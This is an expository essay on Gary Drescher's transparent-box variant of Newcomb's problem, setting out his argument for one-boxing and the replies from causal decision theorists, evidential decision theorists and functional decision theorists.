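# Gary Drescher's transparent-box Newcomb problem and his case against causal decision theory

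## The problem with visible boxes, and why the big box is empty for two-boxers

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. A person chooses between taking one box and taking two, knowing that a very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and filled the boxes accordingly. In 2006 the computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version in which the chooser can see the money before choosing. He argued that a person who sees a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other should take only the million. Drescher has called this advice shockingly counter-intuitive. His argument relies on who gets to see the million, which depends on the exact rules of the problem.

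### Newcomb's original problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced it to philosophers. A small box always holds $1,000. A big box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the chooser cannot see which. She may take only the big box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing).

Some time earlier, the predictor forecast what the chooser would do. It put the million in the big box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The chooser knows this, and she knows that the predictor has been right about many people and, as far as she is aware, has never been wrong. Nothing she does now will change what the boxes hold.

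| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each choice has a simple argument in its favor. One is that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whichever forecast the predictor made, so she should take both boxes. The other is that one-boxers nearly always get a million dollars and two-boxers nearly always get a thousand, so she should take only the big box.

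Readers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem from the start. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Martin Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column over to Nozick, who had gone through the first 148 letters from readers trying to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine of the letter writers favored one-boxing and 37 favored two-boxing. Most of the others thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and five recommended cheating. Professional philosophers lean slightly toward two-boxing. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose it and 31.2% chose one-boxing. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) still treats the problem as a test of which framework for decision theory is correct.

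Two frameworks matter most here. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that one does it. The value of an act A is a weighted average over the possible states S of the world, and the weights are ordinary conditional probabilities:

V(A) = Σ P(S given A) × u(A and S)

Here u is the value of the outcome, measured in dollars. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore favours one-boxing.

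Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause, with everything the act cannot affect held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss comes up heads, that is evidence that the second will too, but the first toss has no influence on the second. For CDT only influence should count in a decision. One way of writing the theory down, which goes back to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a "would" statement:

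U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would hold) × u(A and S)

The money is already in place, so the probability q that the big box would be full is the same whichever act she picks. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of q, so CDT favours it however good the predictor is.

### Drescher's rule

Drescher, who came from artificial intelligence, reached the problem by way of determinism. His book *Good and Real* (MIT Press, 2006) tries to fit consciousness, choice and ethics into a purely mechanical universe. Its fifth chapter, subtitled "inalterability does not imply futility", addresses the worry that if physics has already fixed everything that will happen, choosing may seem pointless, or like something nobody really does. Drescher replies that choosing is a mechanical process in which one works out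 what would be the case given each action, then picks an action according to one's preferences. In a passage that Tom Clark quotes in a 2006 review, also titled *Good and Real*, Drescher compares a choice to the turning of a motor, which exerts force even though it was bound to turn.

Chapter 6, "Newcomb's problem and beyond", applies that account of choice, and chapter 7 turns to ethics. Newcomb's problem suits this purpose because a deterministic world makes the predictor less mysterious. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher describes a predictor that takes a very detailed snapshot of the local state of the universe a few minutes before the choice, then simulates what follows faster than real time. He grants that this is physically implausible but thinks it is at least logically possible, so long as the simulator can avoid simulating itself.

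The original problem meets that condition because the chooser cannot see inside the big box. She does not learn the simulation's result, and the predictor can simulate her without knowing that result in advance. Making the box transparent creates a circle, because what she does may depend on what she sees in the box, which depends on the forecast of what she does.

Others had already thought about looking inside. In his 1974 column Nozick imagined a big box with a transparent far side, through which someone else has been staring for a week, and thought the decision much the same as before. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had the chooser herself see the contents in a paper of 1978. Drescher's version deals with the circle by an exact rule, which can go by the name of the single-simulation rule:

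The predictor simulates the chooser seeing $1,000,000 in the big box. If the simulated chooser takes only the big box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real one. If the simulated chooser takes both boxes, the predictor leaves the real big box empty.

The simulated scene always contains a full box, whatever the predictor later does with the real one. The simulation therefore never needs its own result as an input, which removes the circularity. The book also has a variant with two simulations. Later work on the transparent-box problem often bases the prediction on a full box too. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor fills the box if and only if it forecast that the chooser would one-box upon seeing the million. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states explicitly that the forecast depends only on what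 the chooser would do in front of two full boxes.

### Four policies

Because the chooser sees the big box before acting, her choice can depend on whether it is full or empty. A policy is a rule that covers both cases. The 2022 post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* names the four possible policies. The one-boxer and the two-boxer do the same thing whatever they see. The conformist one-boxes when the big box is full and two-boxes when it is empty. The rebel does the reverse.

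With an infallible predictor and the single-simulation rule, they fare as follows.

| Policy | On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | The real big box | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | takes one | takes one | full | $1,000,000 |
| Conformist | takes one | takes both | full | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | takes both | takes both | empty | $1,000 |
| Rebel | takes both | takes one | empty | $0 |

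Only the response to a full box affects what the predictor does. The one-boxer and the conformist would respond differently to an empty box, but neither ever sees one, so they win the same amount. The two-boxer and the rebel never see a full box. Faced with an empty one, the two-boxer takes both boxes and gets a thousand dollars, while the rebel takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

The sum of $1,001,000 does not appear in the table because it would go only to someone who sees a full big box and takes both, and an infallible predictor never fills the box for such a person. Drescher said in the talk that a person who thinks two-boxing is rational here "would never be presented with a million dollars in the first place". Oddly, the two-boxer misses out on the million because of a choice she makes only in simulation.

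Followers of CDT who saw a million dollars in the big box would take both boxes, because that yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 and neither choice can make the money vanish. The simulation shows them doing this, so the real box is empty when they arrive. EDT has the same problem. It recommends one-boxing in the original problem because the act is good evidence about the contents of a closed box, but someone who can already see the contents has no use for that evidence.

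### Is the problem well defined?

A simpler version of the rule, that the big box is full if and only if the chooser one-boxes, works in the original problem, where the chooser sees the same closed lid in either case. It fails when the boxes are visible, and critics have concluded that the transparent-box problem is incoherent.

The trouble comes from the two policies that respond to what is in the box. The conformist one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty. Either filling makes the forecast correct, so the simple rule does not settle whether she gets a million dollars or a thousand. The rebel is a worse problem because she takes both boxes if the big one is full and only the big one if it is empty. Either filling makes the forecast wrong, so no amount of computing power will help the predictor.

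Drescher answered both complaints in online discussions. One reader raised the conformist's case, comparing it to the strategy of "tit for tat", in which a player repeats whatever the other player last did. Drescher replied that the objection does not touch the version in *Good and Real*. The predictor there does not have to forecast what the chooser does for real. It has to forecast what she would do if she saw the million. Suppose she would one-box in front of a full box, and the predictor leaves the box empty anyway. Then the predictor has made a mistake, even though she goes on to take both boxes. (Drescher added in passing that she would be correct to take both in that case. He has no quarrel with taking the thousand when the big box is empty.)

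Another reader raised the rebel's case and argued that nothing the predictor did could satisfy the conditions of the problem. Drescher answered that the rebel gets an empty box and one-boxes, and that the rules allow this because they do not require an empty box to predict the actual choice.

The charge of incoherence fails under the rules as Drescher states them, because the single-simulation rule gives exactly one filling for each of the four policies. However, the chooser can infer from an empty box only what the predictor thinks she would have done with a full one, which is not direct evidence of what she is about to do.

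### A predictor that sometimes errs

If the predictor is infallible, a chooser who sees the million and considers taking both boxes is considering something that cannot happen. A small chance of error removes this difficulty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about how a chooser would respond to a full box, and every chooser sensibly takes both boxes whenever the big box is empty.

Someone who would one-box in front of a full box finds it full 99 times in 100. The other time she finds it empty and takes the thousand:

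0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Someone who would two-box in front of a full box finds it empty 99 times in 100, and once in 100 she gets everything:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

These figures are almost the same as in the original problem. The extra $10 for the one-boxing policy comes from the rare cases in which the chooser sees that the big box is empty and takes the small one too. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Many of Nozick's correspondents worked out that the threshold in the original problem is an accuracy of about 0.5005, and the same calculation with visible boxes gives about 0.50025.

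An observer would have trouble verifying this kind of accuracy. The chooser's act shows whether the forecast was right only when the big box is full. When it is empty, nobody finds out what she would have done with a full one. The success rate among full boxes also depends on the mix of players. If would-be one-boxers and would-be two-boxers are equally common, 99% of the people who see a million dollars take it alone. With the same predictor, the figure falls to half if only one player in a hundred is a would-be one-boxer.

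In a thousand games, then, would-be two-boxers see the million about ten times. Each time, they leave with $1,001,000, the most anyone can win.

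## Drescher's argument for leaving the thousand dollars

Drescher argues that someone who sees the million in the big box should still leave the thousand dollars, even though it seems to be hers for the taking, because if she were to take both boxes, the million would not be there. He begins with an account of what choosing is, then works through easier examples before reaching the case where the million is visible. In the 2009 talk he warned that these examples were "intuition pumps", Daniel Dennett's name for thought experiments that appeal to the reader's intuitions, and that he had no precise formal theory to support them.

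### Choosing in a settled world

Drescher asks us to imagine a computer program that simulates a world with fairly intelligent agents. The program specifies how the world begins and how to calculate everything that happens next, so everything in that world is determined. One agent has some fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that if it moved right it would get the fruit, and if it moved left it would fall. It prefers the fruit, so it moves right.

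For Drescher that is a choice, and a choice is "a particular kind of computation". The agent still chooses even though its program settled from the outset that it would go right, just as it still adds a list of numbers even though the program settles the total. The agent stays away from the cliff because it worked out what would happen there. An agent that moved at random, or that gave up on reasoning because everything was fixed, would get less fruit. An engineer who wanted agents to reach their goals would therefore build them to choose, and natural selection would favor the same design.

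The agent never moves left, so "if it moved left, it would fall" describes something that does not happen. Drescher calls the link between an act and what would be true if it were done the "would be if" relation, or the subjunctive relation. He mentions David Lewis's and Judea Pearl's formal accounts of such statements, but doubts that either is necessarily the right one for making choices. In particular, he doubts that the relation a chooser needs covers only what her act would cause.

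### The raised hand

In a deterministic universe, only one history can follow from the universe's state at any moment. Drescher defines a predicate P that is true of a total state of the universe if and only if the laws of physics lead from that state to his right hand being up a billion years later.

Now suppose that, on a whim, he wants P to have been true of the universe a billion years ago. He can get his wish by raising his hand, or, if he would rather P had been false, by keeping it down.

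He has not changed the past, nor has he caused it, since causes come before their effects. Yet he says he has "exactly as much choice about the past value of the predicate" as about his hand. Physics fixed both long ago, and if that doesn't make it pointless to raise a hand, it doesn't make it pointless to raise one for the sake of P. CDT, as usually understood, has the awkward implication that a person who cared only about P should be indifferent between raising the hand and keeping it down, because raising it has no influence on the past.

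Given the laws, whether P was true depended on how the particles were arranged at the time, so a powerful enough simulator could have checked it then and paid out money on the result. P differs in this respect from "the last year of peace", which describes 1913 only because war broke out in 1914. The example can look like a verbal trick if P is read as that kind of description.

### Money on the past

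Drescher reads Newcomb's original problem this way. The predictor takes its snapshot and checks whether that state leads, by the laws of physics, to the chooser taking only the big box. If so, it puts the million in that box.

Two links connect her act to the money. The first, between her act and the state in the snapshot, is the link in the hand example: if she were to one-box, that state would have been one that leads to one-boxing. The second, between the snapshot and the contents of the box, is ordinary causation running forward through the simulation. Together, they imply that the million would be there if she one-boxed and not if she two-boxed. She can therefore one-box for the sake of the million without supposing that her act causes it to be there. This is acausal means-end reasoning. According to Clark's review, the book calls the connection a "subjunctive means-end relation".

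Raising the hand cost nothing, whereas one-boxing costs a thousand dollars. The cases are otherwise alike, so anyone who accepts the conclusion about raising the hand but still takes both boxes has to identify a relevant difference between them.

### The same reasoning with the lid off

Drescher argues that under the single-simulation rule, both links still hold when she can see the million. If she were to take both boxes, the snapshot would have captured a state that leads her to take both on seeing a million dollars. The simulation would have shown this, and the predictor would have left the big box empty. So if she took both, the big box would not contain the million, "even though in fact it does, and even though that can't change", as Drescher put it. Taking only the big box is therefore worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, the same as when she couldn't see inside.

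Drescher is comparing two whole histories, not claiming that the money will vanish as the chooser reaches for the small box. In one history, she responds to a visible million by taking only the big box, and the million is real. In the other, she responds to a visible million by taking both boxes, and the only million she ever sees is simulated. The real big box is then empty, so the best she can do is take the thousand.

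If Drescher is right, it can be rational to act for the sake of something one already knows to be true. Clark, a sympathetic reviewer, admitted that after a first reading he did not find the argument intuitive or logically transparent.

Drescher's argument is for the person standing in front of the boxes, whatever she did or didn't do to prepare. He does not soften it into advice to become the kind of person who one-boxes so that predictors will reward you. In an online comment, he pointed out that unless cultivating a disposition removes the later choice altogether, a person still needs a reason to act on it when the time comes, and having cultivated it is not such a reason. He also criticized the philosopher Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, which looks back to a "critical point" before the choice. Drescher objected that if the predictor took its snapshot before the chooser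 was born, Fisher's critical point comes too late, yet a one-boxer can still expect to do better.

### Is there anything left to decide?

An infallible predictor shows the million only to people who will take it and leave the thousand. So a chooser who sees it can apparently deduce that she will one-box. Advising her to one-box then seems pointless, and so does asking whether she would do better with both boxes, since she is not going to take both.

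Anyone who had the program of the agent by the cliff could likewise have deduced that it would go right, but its choice was still real because it went right as a result of comparing right with left. The chooser's one-boxing is also certain only because her deliberation leads to it. If she were disposed to reason, on seeing the million, that the matter was out of her control and she might as well take both boxes, the simulation would have shown her taking both, and she would be looking at an empty box.

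A reader who commented on the talk's transcript accused Drescher of blurring a logical distinction that helps here. In a deterministic universe, the laws, the earlier state and a different act cannot all occur together, but it doesn't follow that the different act is impossible by itself. Similarly, an infallible predictor, a full box and two-boxing cannot all occur together, but that doesn't settle what else would have been different if the chooser had two-boxed. Drescher's answer is that the box would not have been full.

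Her deduction is in any case less reliable than it looks. The simulated chooser also sees a million dollars, whatever she is about to do, and if the simulation is faithful, she reasons as the real one does. If a simulated two-boxer concluded from the full box that she must be about to one-box, she would be wrong. The real chooser can rely on the inference only if she already knows that she is real, and she can't learn this from what she sees, because a simulated chooser would see the same things.

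The post *Why 1-boxing doesn’t imply backwards causation* addresses the worry with the example of a student who has an exam on Friday. He reasons that because the universe is deterministic, his result is already fixed and he may as well go to the beach. The student has confused the actual world, which contains one act and one result, with the alternatives a person constructs in order to choose. In the discussion below the post, its author applies this to the transparent boxes. The actual world contains only one-boxing and a million dollars, but the alternatives considered in deliberation also include two-boxing and a thousand.

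That second pair has a different past from the real one, and the author also defends this difference. Suppose an agent is about to turn left but at the last moment somehow turns right. This alternative breaks the laws of physics unless we adjust the past too. We make that adjustment while constructing the alternative, so causes still run forward within each history. I think this shows that alternatives with different pasts are coherent, but not that a chooser must use them, and the author concedes having no complete theory of counterfactuals.

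Drescher uses a small example to show why every chooser has to set aside something she knows. Suppose act 7 is worth 7 and act 6 is worth 6, and an agent that always picks the best act has just evaluated act 7. Turning to act 6, it reasons, "I always choose the best, and something worth 7 is available, so if I chose act 6 it would have to be worth at least 7." The inference is sound, so to avoid its absurd conclusion the agent must drop a premise while it considers act 6. The natural premise to drop is that it always picks the best act.

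Drescher sorted decision theories by which facts they exclude from the agent's reasoning. CDT keeps all facts about the past and present except those about the agent's own decision-making state, and uses physical law to work out what follows. If the agent may also reason from facts about the future, the result is what he jokingly called Fatalist Decision Theory, on which choice is futile. Someone who says that the chooser has nothing to decide is a fatalist in this sense, because they use the fact that she will one-box as a premise in working out what she should do. Nobody could choose anything by reasoning this way, even without a predictor. Defenders of CDT avoid that mistake, but they keep the fact that the million is in the box, because it is about the present, and conclude that she should take both boxes. They disagree with Drescher about whether the agent should keep that fact.

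### A "modified evidentialist theory"

Near the end of the talk, Drescher said that his book "sketches what could be seen as a modified evidentialist theory". Under his theory, as under EDT, a person may act for the sake of something her act does not cause, and both theories imply one-boxing when the box is closed.

They part when she can see inside, because EDT then takes the contents of the box as given. Allow the predictor a tiny chance of error, so that both acts are possible in front of a full box. Then

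P(full given that she sees it full and one-boxes) = P(full given that she sees it full and two-boxes) = 1

and EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000. Drescher's modification is to let what she sees vary with the act she is considering. The link between her act and the contents stays in force after she has looked.

He also needs the subjunctive relation to be narrower than correlation. The usual example is a gene that causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Smoking is then evidence of having the gene, but abstaining does not reduce the risk of cancer. A common reply in defense of evidential reasoning is that smokers can already feel the desire, so smoking gives them no further evidence about the gene. Drescher described a version where this reply fails because everyone wants to smoke, the gene only strengthens the desire, and people cannot tell whether theirs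 is the stronger kind. Plain EDT still has a reason to abstain in that version, and a modified theory needs grounds for treating the gene differently from the predictor's snapshot. A 2009 review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also called *Good and Real*, describes Drescher's relation as intermediate between causation and correlation, and doubts that anything lies between the two.

### Leaving the thousand beside an empty box

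Under the single-simulation rule, Drescher approves of taking both boxes when the big one is empty, since the predictor never simulated that case. Section 6.3 of the book has a version with two simulations, and there he argues for giving up the $1,000 even when the big box is visibly empty. She would walk away with nothing. Drescher later explained the idea by comparing it with counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. In Nesov's problem, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks for $100. On heads it pays $10,000, but only to someone who, it predicts, would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, the predictor says so, and it asks for the money. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

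0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs $100.

Drescher wrote that in both problems the agent should forfeit a smaller sum for the sake of a larger reward. As someone who would forfeit, she would have received that reward if a random event had gone the other way, but she knows that it did not. Both he and Nesov still use the original probabilities of the coin toss. Their reasoning is therefore updateless, meaning that it picks the best policy by the probabilities held before the observation. Drescher thought Nesov's version was clearer and more dramatic. It needs one simulation instead of two, and the predictor announces the toss, whereas Drescher's chooser has to deduce it.

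Drescher's verdict on the single-simulation rule still holds under updateless reasoning. Taking both boxes when the big one is empty remains the better policy under that rule, judged by the probabilities the agent held before seeing the boxes.

The dual-simulation version does require more of her than the case where she can see the million. When the box is full, she gives up a thousand dollars but takes home a million, whereas when it is empty, she gives up the thousand for the sake of money she knows she will never have. The subjunctive relation can justify this only if she still gives weight to an outcome she has ruled out.

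Drescher draws on physics to support that further step. His book defends Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each on its own branch. If the coin toss was a quantum event, the original probabilities describe something real, and the reward is paid on another branch. Drescher says the forfeit is easier to justify in this case. For other random events, he proposes treating probabilities as though they were quantum branches, and argues that we effectively do this whenever we put a value on an uncertain outcome. He grants that treating them this way would eventually need a justification.

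This leaves Drescher with a lot to justify. A person who buys a lottery ticket values outcomes that may never happen, but she does so before the draw, and she throws the ticket away if it loses. Even if the other branches are real, leaving the thousand requires the chooser to care about money that goes to someone very like her in one of them. A reader could accept everything Drescher says about the full box and still take the thousand when the box is empty.

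### Cooperation that is already known

Drescher also wants to use the argument for ethics. In the talk's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately write down "cooperate" or "defect". They get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If they differ, the defector gets $100 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting pays a dollar more whatever the other player does. But Drescher argues that if both are competent solvers of the same problem, each can predict the other's answer by working out the problem herself, as she could with a sum. If she were to cooperate, the other player would too, and on his account that is her reason for cooperating.

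Drescher uses the transparent boxes to extend this argument to cooperation that has already happened. Suppose someone has helped an agent, and she knows it. Nothing she does now will undo that help, the person she could help in turn may be someone else, and her benefactor may never hear of it. Drescher argues that she can still cooperate for the sake of the help she already has, because if she were to withhold her help, people in similar situations would have withheld theirs. He gives the same reply here as he does with the boxes, where taking the thousand dollars also seems to be pure gain because the million is already visible. He likens the result to the Golden Rule and to Kant's categorical imperative. The link between her choice and the help she received is looser than the link in the box problem, because the predictor simulates her seeing exactly what she will see, while a benefactor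 may have known less than she does or reasoned differently. Drescher's argument assumes that everyone involved is perfectly rational and knows that the others are, which Douglas Hofstadter calls "superrationality". Drescher said he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment for people of more limited rationality.

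## The case for taking both boxes, and the dispute over who does better

Defenders of CDT, or causalists, think one-boxing looks even worse when the chooser can see inside the big box. If she sees the million, she can leave with $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. If the box is empty, she can leave with $1,000 or nothing. Taking the small box gets her an extra $1,000 in both cases, and leaving it behind will not change what is in the big box.

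The same reasoning is more open to dispute when the box is closed. One option dominates another if it turns out better whatever state the world is in, but that is a reason to choose it only if the state doesn't depend on the choice. For example, not studying is more pleasant whether you pass the exam or fail it, but that isn't a reason to skip studying, because studying affects whether you pass. Causalists require only that the choice does not cause the state. Evidentialists, who defend EDT, require that the choice is not evidence about the state, so they reject the argument when the box is closed. Once the chooser can see the money, only one state is possible, so there are no probabilities to dispute. If she leaves the thousand, she breaks what the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the rule that when you are certain what each option will pay, you should take the one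 that pays most.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) takes an example from the philosopher James Joyce in which refusing the thousand looks especially odd. A rich psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. On Friday he paid a million dollars into your account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept it. In Greene's version, the psychologist also tells you whether he made the deposit. If he did, the million has been in your account since Friday, and refusing the bill will not affect it.

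An example in Drescher's book applies the same point to the closed box. The chooser can't see inside, but a friend can, rather like the onlooker in Nozick's column. If she asked the friend which choice would leave her richer, the answer would be to take both boxes, whatever the friend saw. She can work that out without asking, and it seems perverse to ignore advice she knows a well-informed friend would give.

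The example of the friend helps two-boxers mainly against EDT. An evidentialist takes one box when the lid is on and both when it is off, so with the lid on she acts against what she would think best if she saw inside, whatever she saw. Drescher avoids this inconsistency because he takes one box either way. He can also dispute the friend's answer, which compares two sums of money with the contents of the box held fixed. On Drescher's account, if the chooser were to take both boxes, the friend would have been looking at an empty box.

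### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers ask causalists why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Evidentialists can ask this in the original problem because they nearly always collect the million, but in Gibbard and Harper's version they face the same question. The subject first takes the contents of the opaque box and learns what it held, then decides whether to take the thousand dollars in the second box. Since he already knows whether he got the million, his decision about the thousand gives him no new evidence about it, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking the thousand. A reliable predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty for followers of either theory. The people who get rich are those who leave the thousand, which is irrational under both theories.

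Gibbard and Harper concluded that if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. An evidentialist who takes the thousand in the transparent version must accept this, so she can no longer treat the wealth of one-boxers in the original problem as proof that they chose well. But the argument doesn't work against someone who would leave the thousand in both versions. As Greene points out, that person can still ask causal decision theorists why they aren't rich, and can now ask evidentialists too.

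The philosopher Frank Arntzenius gave causalists another example in 2008. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Someone who always backs the Yankees makes an average of

0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

a game, and someone who always backs the Red Sox loses the same amount. Now suppose that before each bet an oracle truthfully tells the bettor whether she is going to win it. If she is going to win, $2 is better than $1, and if she is going to lose, losing $1 is better than losing $2. EDT therefore favors the Red Sox every time, and she loses 70 cents a game on average. The example isn't watertight. If the oracle says that she will lose and she settles on the Red Sox, she can infer that the Yankees will win, which gives her a reason to switch, and it is unclear where her reasoning would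 stop.

Arntzenius was no kinder to people who would leave the thousand beside a visible million. Greene reports that he calls them "insane".

EDT also has critics among defenders of one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend a theory (FDT) that recommends one-boxing even with the million in view, because the chooser's decision procedure determines both her act and an accurate forecast of it. They point out that a follower of EDT would pay to avoid seeing the contents of the big box. Suppose she can buy a lid for it before a 99% reliable predictor makes its forecast. With the lid on, she will take one box and can expect $990,000. With it off, she will take both and can expect $11,000, so under EDT she should pay up to $979,000 for the lid. A causalist expects $11,000 either way and wouldn't pay anything.

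An evidentialist might try to justify leaving the thousand by doubting that she is the real chooser, an idea that *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* explores. If she is in the simulation, leaving the thousand puts a million in the real box, and the real chooser would otherwise get only a thousand. If she is real, leaving it costs her a thousand dollars. So if she wants the real chooser to have the money, she should leave the thousand when the probability that she is simulated exceeds one in a thousand. Causalists can use this argument too, because the simulated choice causes the million to be there. But the argument fails for a selfish chooser, whom Drescher also means to persuade. She has nothing to gain inside a simulation, so only the case where she is real matters to her, and there she does better by taking both boxes.

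### The rigged exam

In his 2009 talk, while still discussing the closed box, Drescher responded to the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality. Two-boxers, he said, think of the situation as an exam in which a perverse grader gives points only for wrong answers. A good student gets a bad grade and can only lament her rationality. Drescher found this "highly suspect" because the student doesn't know about the grading, whereas the chooser has heard how the predictor works and can take it into account.

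This answer needs more support. A student who hears about the grading in advance can raise her grade by writing wrong answers. But the chooser acts after the predictor has filled the boxes, so she is more like a student who finds her grade already printed on the exam, based on a prediction of what she will write. A causalist would say that this second student may as well answer correctly. To disagree, Drescher has to rely on his main argument, that her grade would have been different if she were to answer differently.

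Yudkowsky and Soares separately object that the predictor doesn't reward irrationality. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could enrich the followers of this rule and punish everyone else, and nobody would conclude that it was a good rule. That predictor would reward people for how they decide, whereas the predictor in the box problem responds only to what they would do. It would give the million even to someone who leaves the thousand because she dislikes small boxes.

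Greene agrees. He thinks the predictor rewards one-boxing, which causalists consider irrational, and he reads Gibbard and Harper as claiming only that. In his view, causalists should accept that rational people end up worse off in these problems, and shouldn't blame the predictor. This seems right, and it leaves causalists with a coherent position. But then they can't dismiss two-boxers' smaller winnings as the result of unfair treatment, as they could if the predictor punished people for believing in CDT.

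### Two ways of keeping score

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that one-boxers clearly do better in the first place. Schwarz is a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections. He calls the advice to leave the thousand "insane", although he admits, of a similar disagreement about blackmail, that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. His argument about payoffs is more useful. If you compare people who are looking at a million dollars, those who take both boxes leave with a thousand more. Schwarz says that the same is true of people looking at an empty box. (Under Drescher's single-simulation rule that part doesn't hold, because Drescher would take the thousand there too, so the two sides tie.)

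Yet would-be one-boxers are far richer overall, because they see the million far more often. Similarly, a hospital can have better results than its rival with both mild and serious cases and still lose more of its patients, if it takes in more of the serious cases. We wouldn't blame the hospital for that, and causalists think we should likewise judge choosers by what they do with the boxes in front of them. Their opponents reply that a hospital's treatments don't determine how ill its patients are when they arrive, whereas how a chooser would respond to seeing the million determines whether she sees it.

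Schwarz accepts that the overall comparison makes sense as an engineer's question about which agent to build. He doubts that the answer would always be FDT, since someone might set out to give followers of FDT bad options. For a world like ours, he would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about other people, or has enough pride to refuse a blackmailer even when refusing leaves it worse off. Such an agent would get many of the benefits of cooperation without changing its decision theory. It would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz says situations of this kind practically never arise. Their rarity may be a good reason for an engineer not to worry about them, but it doesn't settle what a person in one of them should do.

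He also describes a case in which followers of FDT seem to do worse. Someone is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, she might well not exist, and she would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT tells her to have children, while a follower of CDT in her place has none and enjoys life more. Her existence corresponds to the visible million. Someone who accepts Drescher's reasoning about the boxes could reply that she is accepting misery in return for a benefit she really has, but the advice is much harder to accept here, and the difficulty doesn't come from payoffs rigged against a theory.

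Greene explains the dispute by comparing decision theorists to pharmacologists, who vary a drug and measure its effect on a disease. If decision theorists vary the act and hold constant everything it doesn't cause, they will find that taking both boxes always yields a thousand dollars more. If they vary the decision theory a person follows, and the predictor then makes its prediction, they will find that theories recommending one-boxing tend to make their followers millionaires. Both findings are about cause and effect, so on this view the two sides needn't disagree about what causes what, only about which experiment shows what is rational.

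Greene prefers to test theories by whether they help people get what they want. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can all stop people from getting what they want, and he finds it odd to add rationality to the list. He excludes experiments that reward or punish people for following a particular theory. Poisoning everyone who takes a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective, and for the same reason, Schwarz's hypothetical case of someone who persecutes followers of FDT doesn't count against FDT.

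His diagnosis fits Yudkowsky and Soares better than it fits Drescher. They argue from how well followers of a theory tend to do. Drescher mentions that one-boxers fare better, but his central claim is about a single act by a single person. Like the causalists, he compares acts, but he disagrees with them about what to hold constant.

### Binding oneself beforehand

Suppose the chooser hears about the transparent boxes before the predictor makes its forecast, and someone offers to bind her to leave the thousand. CDT and EDT both advise her to accept, because the commitment will cause the predictor to fill the big box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if committing to an act is rational, so is behaving predictably as though one had committed to it. Commitments take foresight and can be expensive, and someone who predictably leaves the thousand without one can still get the million.

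Offering a causalist the chance to commit in advance also reveals a difference between Newcomb's problem and the case of a gene that causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. She would gladly commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, but she would refuse to commit to never smoking, since giving up cigarettes wouldn't change the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares take this to show that the two problems differ in a way that matters to a decision, even though the act affects neither the forecast nor the gene.

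Causalists reply that a good reason to bind oneself beforehand isn't a reason to act that way afterward. The commitment causes the million to be there, but once the agent sees the million, leaving the thousand only causes the loss of a thousand dollars. Similarly, if an eccentric offered a fortune to anyone who sincerely believed that 7 is an even number, it would be sensible to take a pill that produced the belief, even though the belief would be false. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the predictor pays for an act rather than a state of mind, as the eccentric does. That makes the box problem fairer, but the act still comes after the payment, so the causalist's point about timing still holds.

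Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether someone who follows CDT would choose to keep following it. If she could rewrite her own mind, she would make herself one-box in all future problems of this kind, but keep taking both boxes wherever the predictor had already made its forecast. They think a theory whose followers would abandon it at the first opportunity is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. Some causalists, including Joyce, accept the inconsistency and do not consider it irrational.

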